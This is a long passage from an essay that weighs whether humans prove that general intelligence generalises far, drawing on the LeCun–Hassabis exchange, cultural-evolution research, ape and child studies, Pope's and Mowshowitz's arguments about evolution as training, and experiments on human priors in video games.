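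Goldfeder and colleagues also put the theorem in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This argument is separate from the theorem, and it assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. But somebody who learns to read can use that skill in law, medicine and cookery. A general learner has to divide its effort less when its tasks have more in common.

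They have a stronger case when they say that doing well requires assumptions about the problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) argues that many standard learning algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model that represents a bias. We can reasonably expect such an algorithm to do as well as its model allows, but not to do well without a model. By the same reasoning, people must have biases too. The theorem doesn't show whether those biases suit only life on the savannah or almost any place with stable objects, causes and repeating patterns.

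### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had argued for specialisation before the 2026 paper. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the term artificial general intelligence "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised. He was blunter on a December 2025 podcast, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and that our sense of being general was an illusion. He gave chess as an example of something people are terrible at.

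Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical lesson of the No Free Lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialise to some degree around what it is learning. But he said human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers), which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

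Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. He accepted that Carlsen may not play perfectly, since his memory and his time to choose a move are limited. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their paper that they were not confusing the two terms, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, it has finite memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

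This is a good reply to the appeal to Turing machines. Like Ruthenis's comparison with Turing-completeness, that appeal is weak because it applies to an old laptop too. Unlimited time and memory would also remove most of what makes one learner better than another in practice.

But the share of all possible tasks that a mind can learn is no better as a measure of its generality. LeCun has made the same argument about eyesight, using a million signals that are each on or off, but ten signals are enough to show the problem. Ten signals can form 1,024 patterns, and there are 2^1024, or about 1.8 × 10^308, possible rules for assigning yes or no to each pattern. A mind that could learn a trillion trillion of these rules would still cover less than one part in 10^280. Cats, people and any future superintelligence would all score practically zero, so the measure can't distinguish a narrow mind from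 a broad one. Nearly all of the rules are also arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn.

The invention of chess is harder to reconcile with the idea that people can only do well at what evolution prepared them for. It doesn't refute LeCun's claim about how well people play, because people can invent a game without playing it perfectly. Chess, the 747 and the submarine were also the work of many people, so they are better evidence about humanity than about an individual brain.

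### Where they disagree about words and where about facts

Much of this disagreement is about what the term "general intelligence" means. Both sides accept that evolution made people better at some things than others, that no finite system can learn everything, and that people can learn a remarkable variety of useful skills. Goldfeder and colleagues even write that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Hassabis calls this ability general intelligence, and LeCun does not.

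One reader of *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found it odd that LeCun denies that artificial general intelligence exists while expecting machines to surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, which is what most people mean by the term. Another wrote that people can learn "anything not everything". Someone might become a surgeon, a concert pianist or a tax lawyer, but nobody has time to learn every profession. LeCun's side is right that even "anything" is too strong, since no amount of practice will let a person play chess as well as the best programs.

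Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that words matter a great deal when they define the goal of a whole field. They add that treating humans as the model of generality might lead researchers to aim too low. This is reasonable advice about research goals. The goal they propose, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Anyone who worries about Claim 1 would worry about such a system, whether or not it counts as general.

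The main factual disagreement is about how quickly human learning gets worse as tasks become less like the ones our ancestors faced. Hassabis is close to the truth if people learn calculus nearly as readily as they learn to throw, and LeCun is closer if they learn it only slowly, with heavy teaching and many failures. Carlsen's results against computers can't settle this, because they measure the gap between the best human and the best machine, not how well humans learn one kind of task compared with another.

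Whether a broad system must be worse at individual tasks is also a factual question. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will be worse at predicting the structures than a specialist. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction with a design made for that task, and they note that training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them. But they allow an exception for a system that sends each task to a suitable specialised part. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing among many candidate models by testing them on held-out data reduces accuracy only slightly. If so, one system could handle many tasks by using specialised parts, much as the brain may do.

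### General intelligence without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree with LeCun that people overlook their own limits. Humans can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. But they keep the term "general intelligence", by which they mean being able to use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. They hold that every intelligent system has some degree of it.

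One argument that human intelligence is specialised is that general intelligence is not a single capacity, and that no single number can measure it without arbitrary choices. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 at planning and 2 at vision, while another scores 6 at both. If the two skills count equally, the second system has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. If planning counts double, the first wins by about 6.7 to 6. Nothing about the two systems determines which weights to use, and a real comparison would need weights for a vast number of goals and environments.

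Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI must progress along a single path from narrow ability through human level to superintelligence. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. If so, a ridiculous mistake wouldn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. An excellent IQ test score also wouldn't show that a system can do much else.

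Unlike LeCun, who treats the human claim to generality as an illusion, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it makes sense to compare breadth. They think humans are broader than chess programs or self-driving cars by almost any plausible measure, even though no measure is uniquely correct. They would presumably object to ranking systems by a single speed of learning, as Goldfeder and colleagues propose, because one system may learn languages faster and another may learn movement faster.

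Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also challenges Yudkowsky's core of general intelligence, but does not refute it. A single learning process can produce abilities that are uneven and impossible to rank on one scale. Still, without a single scale, humans are a less clear-cut proof that general intelligence generalises far. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe language models as arguably still much narrower than humans, but add that this depends on how we divide the world into environments, domains and tasks.

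## The case that culture, not individual transfer, explains human reach

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that people who talk about general intelligence have one of two formulas in mind:

- general intelligence = general learning algorithm + data
- general intelligence = learning algorithm + general data

One explanation for the range of things people can do is that the brain has a general method of learning that would do well with almost any experience. Another is that the method needn't be special, and people can do so much because other people teach them. A commenter who did not fully endorse this division linked the first explanation with Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence* and the second with *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich.

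The two camps describe the Moon landing differently, and both descriptions are accurate. The first focuses on what human brains can do, because a species that evolved in Africa solved a problem far outside anything its ancestors had met. The second focuses on what a society had already learned. The United States had to recruit engineers who had built rockets for the Nazis, and put them in charge, and the astronauts also relied on modern training.

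### How people live in so many places

The theory behind the second formula is that humans depend on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until they go beyond what one person could invent. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture with the same title as his book, Henrich (2016) asks how people can live in so many different habitats with few genetic adaptations to particular ones. Pinker and others answer that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", in which they reason about cause and effect and so can improvise whatever tools, traps and medicines a new place requires.

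Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees but think "none of us is nearly smart enough" to work out how to live in even one habitat. They ask the reader to imagine arriving in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They burned seal fat in soapstone lamps because there were no trees, and strengthened their driftwood bows with a web of sinew. To catch a seal, a hunter tethered a wisp of down over its breathing hole and waited, sometimes for hours, for the down to move.

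The two theories make different predictions about whether people understand their own techniques. If somebody reasoned out each technique and explained it to the rest, most users should know why it works. Boyd and colleagues give a counterexample from Fiji, where women reduce their risk of poisoning by avoiding certain fish during pregnancy. The women agree on which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons.

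Techniques can also improve without anyone understanding them. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, in *Cultural Evolution*, imagine a young hunter who copies the average arrow length of the three most successful hunters he knows. Suppose five hunters use arrows of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 centimetres, the best length is 72, and success depends only on length. The three most successful hunters use arrows of 60, 70 and 80 centimetres, so the learner makes his 70 centimetres long. That is much closer to the best length than the group's average of 80, even though he knows nothing about aerodynamics.

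### Burke and Wills

Explorers who had to manage without local knowledge provide a rough test of the theory. In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath give the example of the expedition Robert Burke led across Australia in 1860. Burke set out for the north coast from a base camp at Cooper's Creek, in the interior, with William Wills, John King and a man named Gray. They took several camels, a horse and twelve weeks' food. They reached tidal swamps near the coast after eight weeks, but ran short of food on the way back and began to eat their animals. Gray died. When the other three got back to the base camp, their support party had recently left.

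The nearest outpost, Mount Hopeless, was 240 kilometres away across desert. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the three men couldn't carry enough water to reach it, so they stayed by the creek. They couldn't catch the fish in it or trap birds or rats. The local Yandruwandha people, who were living well in the same place, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Then Burke quarrelled with the Yandruwandha and drove them off by firing his pistol.

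The explorers had seen enough to gather nardoo and bake their own cakes. The cakes satisfied their hunger, but the men kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, which the body needs to use the nutrients in food. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. Burke and Wills did not know the full procedure and soon died. Henrich and McElreath attribute their deaths to poisoning and starvation. King went to the Yandruwandha for help, and they kept him alive for months until a search party arrived.

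Henrich concludes that "no general intelligence bailed them out". That is true, but the men were exhausted and close to starvation, and had little time to experiment. Their failure is better evidence of what people can do at short notice than of what a healthy person could work out in ten years.

Sir John Franklin's ships froze in off King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men died in a region where, according to Boyd in *Culture*, Inuit had lived for at least 700 years. But even good hunters might have starved, because 129 men are a lot to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island with a small crew. He sought out the local Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived. As far as anyone knows, Amundsen was no more intelligent than Franklin's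 officers, but he had teachers. His success is as much evidence for efficient human learning as for culture.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they were living in their home environment. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered roughly what kayaks, bows and fish spears were like, and they had a strong motive to make them, because the tools would have let them hunt caribou and catch the plentiful local fish. But for about forty years they could not work out how. When other Inuit arrived around 1862 and showed them, they took up the tools at once.

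Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna produced a similar effect in a laboratory. They asked people to reproduce a picture with complicated image-editing software and then write instructions for the next generation. Some learners saw the work and instructions of one predecessor, while others saw those of five. By the tenth generation, everyone who learned from five predecessors was more skilled than anyone who learned from one. Both groups had the same task and incentives, so the difference came from the number of predecessors.

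### Young children and apes

If culture explains most of human success, young children should resemble other apes in many ways but be much better at learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and choosing a tool that would work. In the social tasks, the children and apes had to follow a person's gaze, work out what somebody was trying to do, or copy a solution.

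| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The largest gap by far between children and apes is in social learning. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) reports that when an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube, children followed the example, while apes bit the tube or tried to break it. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes, since that should have put the children ahead on physical tasks too.

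The tie between chimpanzees and children on physical tasks depends partly on one causality trial, in which the subject had to rake in a reward with a stick. In that trial, 74 per cent of chimpanzees succeeded, against 23 per cent of children. Without it, the children average about 80 per cent on causality and the chimpanzees about 63. Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctive human ability may be to understand hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. This would be much closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

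The test may also be too blunt to detect differences in physical reasoning. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on it as apes. Monkeys may reason about objects as well as chimpanzees do, but a test on which so many species get similar scores is weak evidence that human children have no advantage. The difference between 86 and 10 per cent in social learning is too large to dismiss in this way, though it comes from only three trials per subject.

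### Somebody had to invent each technique

An obvious reply to the cultural theory is that somebody has to invent a technique before others can copy it, so a society that only imitated, even perfectly, would never learn anything new. The engineers whom the Americans recruited, for example, had built large rockets when nobody had done so before.

The cultural theorists' own mathematics supports part of this reply. Suppose that knowing which foods are safe is worth 10 points to a forager, and finding out alone takes effort equal to 4 points, which leaves 6. Copying takes no effort, so the first few copiers get nearly 10. As copiers become more common, more of them copy other copiers, so their information is more often out of date when conditions change. Copying keeps spreading until it is right only 60 per cent of the time and is also worth 6. The average forager is then no better off than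 in a population with no copying at all. Henrich and McElreath explain that copying raises the average only if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate, or lets improvements accumulate. The theory therefore still depends on individual learners.

Boyd and colleagues answer that inventions usually come in small steps, through luck or through new combinations of old parts. Their example is the kayak keel. Hunters in West Greenland could not aim a gun from a kayak because the boat veered off course when they stopped paddling. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, and then fastened a board to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The board worked badly, but younger hunters copied it. Because they were embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them under the waterline. There the boards turned out to keep the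 kayak steady, and small improvements followed over the next fifty years.

Luck helped, but Reimer had identified the problem, tried two solutions and borrowed an idea from a very different kind of boat. This is a modest case of individual transfer, so the reply is right that individual reasoning contributes to culture, and the cultural theorists agree. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives individual intelligence a key role, but argues that a population with fairly weak intelligence can, over generations, outdo any single genius. The reply does not show that one person, starting with a log, could have developed the kayak.

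Rocketry is harder for the theory to explain than kayaks. The first crew that tried to land on the Moon had no earlier crew to copy, and engineers had to calculate what would happen in conditions that no one had experienced. The landing succeeded. The engineers used physics that other people had discovered over centuries, but they also had to understand it. According to the BBC's account, people who understand a problem from first principles make faster progress than people who rely on imitation and trial and error.

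### Animals that live among people

Access to human culture is not enough for a chimpanzee to learn to talk, cook and count as a human does. People have tried raising chimpanzees in human homes, and Boyd and colleagues concede that chimpanzees "cannot be socialized to become humans". The apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study had also grown up in close contact with human carers, but they still did badly at learning from a demonstration.

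This is a good objection to the view that the learner hardly matters, and to cfoster0's suggestion that humans and other animals may run much the same learning algorithms. It is a weaker objection to Henrich's view that evolution made humans unusually good at copying, because the chimpanzee may lack a talent for imitation rather than a general ability to solve problems.

However, the ability to learn from others and the ability to learn alone may not be separate. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orang-utans from two species, one of which is more sociable in the wild. The more sociable species was better at solving problems, although both lived in similar conditions. They propose that when animals have more chances to learn from each other, evolution also favours mental abilities that help with individual learning. If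 the same thing happened in our ancestors, culture may have helped produce the general learning ability that Yudkowsky and Sutskever believe in.

### Searching among too many possibilities

A third reply is that there are too many possible techniques for any number of people to find good ones by trial and error. Suppose a recipe has ten steps with ten options for each, and only one of the 10^10 combinations works. A thousand people who each tried a new combination every day for a thousand years would test less than 4 per cent of them. With twenty steps, they would have practically no chance of finding the one that works. On this argument, humans must have some general ability to see which possibilities are worth trying, and culture only stores the results.

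The calculation assumes that a nearly correct recipe is as useless as a completely wrong one. If each correct step helps a little, people can work out the steps one at a time and need at most 100 trials instead of ten billion. This seems to be true of nardoo, because each stage of its preparation removes some of the poison.

Boyd and colleagues make the same point about bows with a model from the biologist Ronald Fisher. A design has n features and lies at a distance d from the best possible one. A random change of size r is an improvement with a probability of roughly

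1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When r is a tenth of d, the chance is about 44 per cent with 10 features, 31 per cent with 100 and 6 per cent with 1,000. The number of features therefore does make large changes risky, as the reply claims. But if people make the change ten times smaller, the chance with 1,000 features goes back up to 44 per cent. Each success then gains less, so a population needs many generations and has to preserve what it gains.

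An experiment that the BBC describes suggests that people can improve a technique without understanding it. Participants placed weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a slope faster, and each passed on their best attempt. Later participants did much better than earlier ones but showed no sign of understanding why. The task was made easier, though, by the fact that they could see at once how fast the wheel rolled. Mistakes in preparing cassava, a root that releases cyanide, are harder to notice. Partial preparation removes the bitter taste and the immediate danger but can still leave enough poison to paralyse people's legs over time. South American peoples nevertheless found a complete method over thousands of years.

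Natural selection is a further problem for this reply, because it searches an enormous number of possibilities without any intelligence and has produced eyes and wings. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, even say that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning. Cultural evolution does work much faster than natural selection. Some of that speed probably comes from people's ability to guess which changes will help, so the reply is partly right. But that ability could be fairly weak, or it could be a collection of separate knacks for handling tools, plants and animals. The number of possibilities doesn't show that it must be a single core of general intelligence.

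The reply is most convincing where small steps give no sign of progress. A proof with one false step may prove nothing, and a spacecraft that is slightly too slow never leaves Earth's orbit. Engineers can test the parts separately, but they need a theory to work out which parts to build.

### A brain, an educated person or a civilisation

Whether humans prove that general intelligence generalises far depends on what is supposed to be general. The cases of the Polar Inuit and, less reliably, Burke and Wills suggest that a human brain without other people's knowledge is poor evidence for far generalisation. But the comparison with apes shows that humans are exceptionally good at learning from others. This ability covers both seal hunting and calculus, so it is general in an important sense, though it produces little without somebody to learn from.

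A person can do far more with education. Amundsen learned to live in the Arctic, and a student can learn rocket engineering. Both examples show efficient learning, at least where a couple of winters or a university course is enough, though foragers take years to become skilled hunters. But if domain-specific tuning includes what teachers do, these examples are weak evidence that people can do well without it.

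A civilisation comes closest to meeting Claim 1 as Vika and colleagues worded it. Nobody outside humanity trained it in rocketry, and it still reached the Moon. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, treat cumulative culture as a form of collective intelligence, which fits the idea of a civilisation as a single learner. Pope also credits culture for humanity's rapid rise. But a civilisation contains many separate learners who specialise, correct one another and replace those who die. The Moon landing shows that such a system can master a domain far from any its founders knew, after tens of thousands of years of accumulated work, but it is much weaker evidence that one learner could do so alone.

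## What counts as training for a human being

Claim 1 concerns domains that a system was "not optimized for during training". The developers of an AI system can usually say when its training started, what went into it and when it stopped, but nobody can say this about a person. Natural selection shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each brain starts learning before birth and is still learning during the task meant to test it. Whether people pass the test depends on how much of this history we count as training.

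### Three readings of human training

If the training is genetic evolution, everything a person learns in life, including what she learns in an engineering degree, is something the trained system does by itself. Soares takes this view of rocket engineers. If the training is a person's life until she meets a task, evolution only supplies the starting point, and the test is her first attempt. The broadest reading also counts any practice she gets in the task as training and tests her afterwards.

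The table applies these readings to five cases. "Yes" means people do well in a domain their training did not cover, as Claim 1 requires.

| Case | Training is genetic evolution | Training is life before the task | Training also includes practice in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling on carpet, after learning on hardwood | No: our ancestors moved over all kinds of ground | Yes, if a change of surface makes a new domain | No: the training includes carpet |
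| Hunting big game, after hunting larvae | No: our ancestors hunted large animals | No: the first hunt goes badly | No: the training includes hunts |
| Driving a car | Yes: people learn it in hours | No: a beginner cannot drive safely | No: the training includes driving |
| Calculus | Yes: many people learn it | No: a beginner cannot do it | No: the training includes calculus |
| Walking on the Moon | Yes: astronauts managed it | Yes, unless rehearsal on Earth counts as tuning | No: the training includes rehearsal |

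Whether a case supports Claim 1 depends on what counts as training, most clearly for driving and calculus. No ancestor did either, so both are good evidence for the claim if evolution is the training, although inherited eyesight helps with driving. Neither is evidence if the test is a first attempt, because on the first day a learner stalls the car and a student can't differentiate x². Crawling on carpet isn't evidence if evolution is the training, but it might be if the test is a first attempt, though that is doubtful.

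Hunting big game doesn't show that human intelligence generalises far, however training is defined. The commenter who raised it wanted to show that people need fresh training, and it does show this if the test is a first attempt. But someone who counts evolution as the training wouldn't call hunting a new domain.

Walking on the Moon is the only case where people immediately succeeded at something far from anything in human history. The Apollo astronauts were moving around well within minutes, but they had rehearsed on Earth, partly in harnesses that took most of their weight. Walking on the Moon is also more like crawling on carpet than like calculus, because the astronauts were using a familiar skill under changed conditions. Whether one-sixth of normal gravity makes a new domain depends on how we measure the distance between domains.

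If practice in a task counts as training, nothing that anyone has practised can count as new. No learner, human or machine, could then satisfy Claim 1 by learning something. This reading is useful only for judging new cases within a practised domain, such as an integral that a student has never seen.

### Whether study is domain-specific tuning

Tuning a neural network changes the strengths of its connections. Studying changes connections in the brain too, so if we go by the mechanism, a calculus course is domain-specific tuning.

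However, the condition is meant to pick out abilities that developers never set out to give a system, which suggests that self-directed study should not count as training. If a system became good at virology by reading a library on its own initiative, its developers would not have tuned it for virology, and few people would be reassured that the reading took a month.

By this standard, a teenager who borrows a calculus textbook and works through it has had little tuning, even though the author chose the exercises for learners. A pupil in a compulsory class has had more, because other people chose the subject, set the problems and corrected the answers. Most human learning falls between the two. Humans are therefore good evidence that a learner can extend itself to new domains, but weaker evidence that it can do so without anybody preparing the material.

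### Evolution as an outer process

On one view, evolution is the training, and natural selection is something like a developer. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes two nested processes. The outer one is evolution, which works over generations and in which success is measured by number of offspring. The inner one is learning, which happens within a single life. Evolution can't adjust a brain's connections directly. It changes the genes, which provide rules for wiring up a brain, and the brain then learns from experience.

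Zador gives the example of a fruit-eating animal, which could inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local groves are. He also explains why evolution doesn't leave everything to learning. Suppose two species reach the same adult level of performance, but one starts at 98 per cent of that level at birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive. Learning is worth the delay only if it eventually leads to better performance, as it may when the surroundings change within a lifetime.

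### Pope's argument

Pope accepts that there are two processes but denies that evolution trained modern people and then released them into a new environment. A woman born in Paris never lived on the savannah. She has been learning since birth from her own senses and rewards, in modern surroundings. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs" of much the same system on different data. If she is good at calculus, that is because calculus was in her training data, not because a mind trained on the savannah generalised to it.

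This removes the "yes" answers for driving and calculus from the table. Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to each generation widening the training data for the next, a process he says we sometimes call science. He concludes that the human case gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in generality without a matching extension of the training data. He also expects AI systems to struggle to become competent in a new domain without gathering data from it, just as scientific theory makes limited progress without experiments.

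He still has to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before evolution makes one. He says that in other animals, what each generation learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The jump came from keeping more of what each generation learned, and didn't require brains to become suddenly more general.

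Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of learning steps in each of many small models and then deleting them. Researchers have tried nested training on a smaller scale. One method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner process than in its outer one, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation. Pope allows that AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data, but he doesn't think human evolution is evidence that it will.

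The account of other animals is oversimplified, since young songbirds learn songs from adults and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. But these animals rarely improve on what they learn this way, so a weaker contrast with humans remains. In a later reply to critics, Pope allowed that sudden progress might also have needed other conditions, such as not being a purely aquatic species. He argued that any explanation that includes the unused learning as a necessary condition has the same implications for AI. The argument is valid, but critics can deny that this condition was necessary.

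Pope's argument also doesn't challenge the part of the existence proof that concerns learning efficiency. A commenter on Pope's essay wrote that brains show it is possible to learn vastly more efficiently than deep neural networks do. Someone could agree with Pope that people are good at calculus because they trained on it and still be impressed by how little training they needed.

### Mowshowitz's response

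Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. This prompted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, to reply in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He praised some of the essay's distinctions between evolution and AI training but thought its central claim was false, or at least strongly overstated.

His best argument starts from an imagined history in which civilisation developed by slow, steady gains over millions of years and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible. It would be strange if this history did nothing to make us less worried about AI. If it would have been reassuring, the actual history must be at least slightly worrying.

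Pope's conclusion follows if we are certain that he has found the cause of the human jump and that AI training lacks it, but Mowshowitz is right if we have any doubt. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure of Pope's account. She puts the chance of a similar jump in AI at 10 per cent if the account is correct and, because of the human example, at 60 per cent if it is wrong. Her overall estimate should be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 20 per cent, twice what it would be if she had no doubts.

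Mowshowitz also questions whether the separate training runs are reassuring. If a modern human is a fresh system whose abilities and aims depend on its own data and conditions, then the abilities and aims of a new AI system will likewise depend on its data and training methods, which developers keep changing. He adds that Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble human culture. AI systems that improve AI training are like people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that seek out data are like people who create lessons for their children. He argues that if human generality came from this kind of support, that is a reason to expect AI systems to become more general.

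This last point depends on AI systems being able to learn by themselves. Mowshowitz mentions Steven Byrnes's observation that the language models of the time could not learn autonomously, whereas humans and AlphaZero could. A model that can't retain what it works out can't teach itself the way the teenager with the library book does.

Neither writer settles which reading of human training is correct. Pope better describes what happens to a person, who does learn calculus from calculus lessons. But treating evolution as the training raises a different question: whether an outer process can produce a learner that masters things the process never selected for. Human beings show that it can, whether or not their lessons also count as training.

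### What the genome has room for

If evolution explains much of why people learn new subjects quickly, they are less impressive as general learners. Sutskever argues that humans have a general ability to learn, using mathematics and coding as evidence because they seem too recent for evolution to have helped. Zador's estimate of how much information the genome can hold gives some idea of what evolution could have supplied.

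The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes at least 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome can specify all of them.

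A human brain must therefore get its wiring from fairly compact rules plus experience. This fits the idea of a simple, general way of learning, and Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity may favour wiring rules that work widely. As evidence, he points to the similar wiring of the visual and auditory cortex.

But Zador's main conclusion is that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genes. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species build burrows like those of their biological parents. A one-gigabyte genome can easily hold instincts like these, and tendencies to learn some things faster than others. He thinks people, too, learn quickly because their brains have so much innate structure, and that what we call general intelligence is a rather specialised set of human abilities.

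Zador's argument also affects comparisons between people and machines. An artificial neural network often starts with random connections, so its training has to supply both what people inherit through evolution and what they learn in childhood. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as supervised learning, the usual term for training on labelled examples. If a person needs ten hours to learn to drive and a machine needs ten thousand, part of the difference is that the person's ten hours don't include the evolution that shaped the human brain.

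People may learn mathematics and coding with machinery that evolved for other purposes, so the size of the genome rules out very little for these skills. Zador suspects that language and reason were relatively easy to add once that older machinery existed. If so, people may learn even a recent skill with a lot of inherited help.

### A video game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know when they play a game for the first time. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked but kept the layout and the shortest route to the door the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The players knew to use the arrow keys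 and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
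| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Objects, meanings, empty space and similarity all hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did so. With all the visual cues hidden, people wandered almost at random and took 20 minutes on average, about eleven times as long as in the original. That average may understate how hard most people would find this version, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing.

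Dubey and colleagues trained an AI agent on similar versions of a smaller game to check whether the altered games were simply more confusing to look at. The agent did about as well without recognisable objects or visible empty space as with them, which suggests that people had slowed down because they couldn't use their knowledge. The agent did take nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Its type of network has a built-in preference for visual similarity, so in that version it also lost the use of a prior.

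The players learned some of what they knew during their own lives. Babies seem to have a basic notion of objects at two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. People also have to learn that keys open doors. The experiment therefore measures everything people bring to a task, without separating what came from evolution from what they learned.

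The results still cast some doubt on the claim that coding owes little to a prior. The players took under two minutes to pick up a game they had never seen, but much of their speed came from familiar pictures the designers had put in it, rather than from a general talent for learning. People designed programming languages too, with words such as "if" and "print" and layouts that are easy to read. Mathematicians have had centuries to improve their notation in the same way. Both subjects are new in evolutionary terms, but their inventors may have shaped them to fit what people already find natural.

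People did finish the hardest version, and Sutskever could reply that a slow learner would not have managed this. But they still had some useful knowledge, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

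### What mathematicians' brains show

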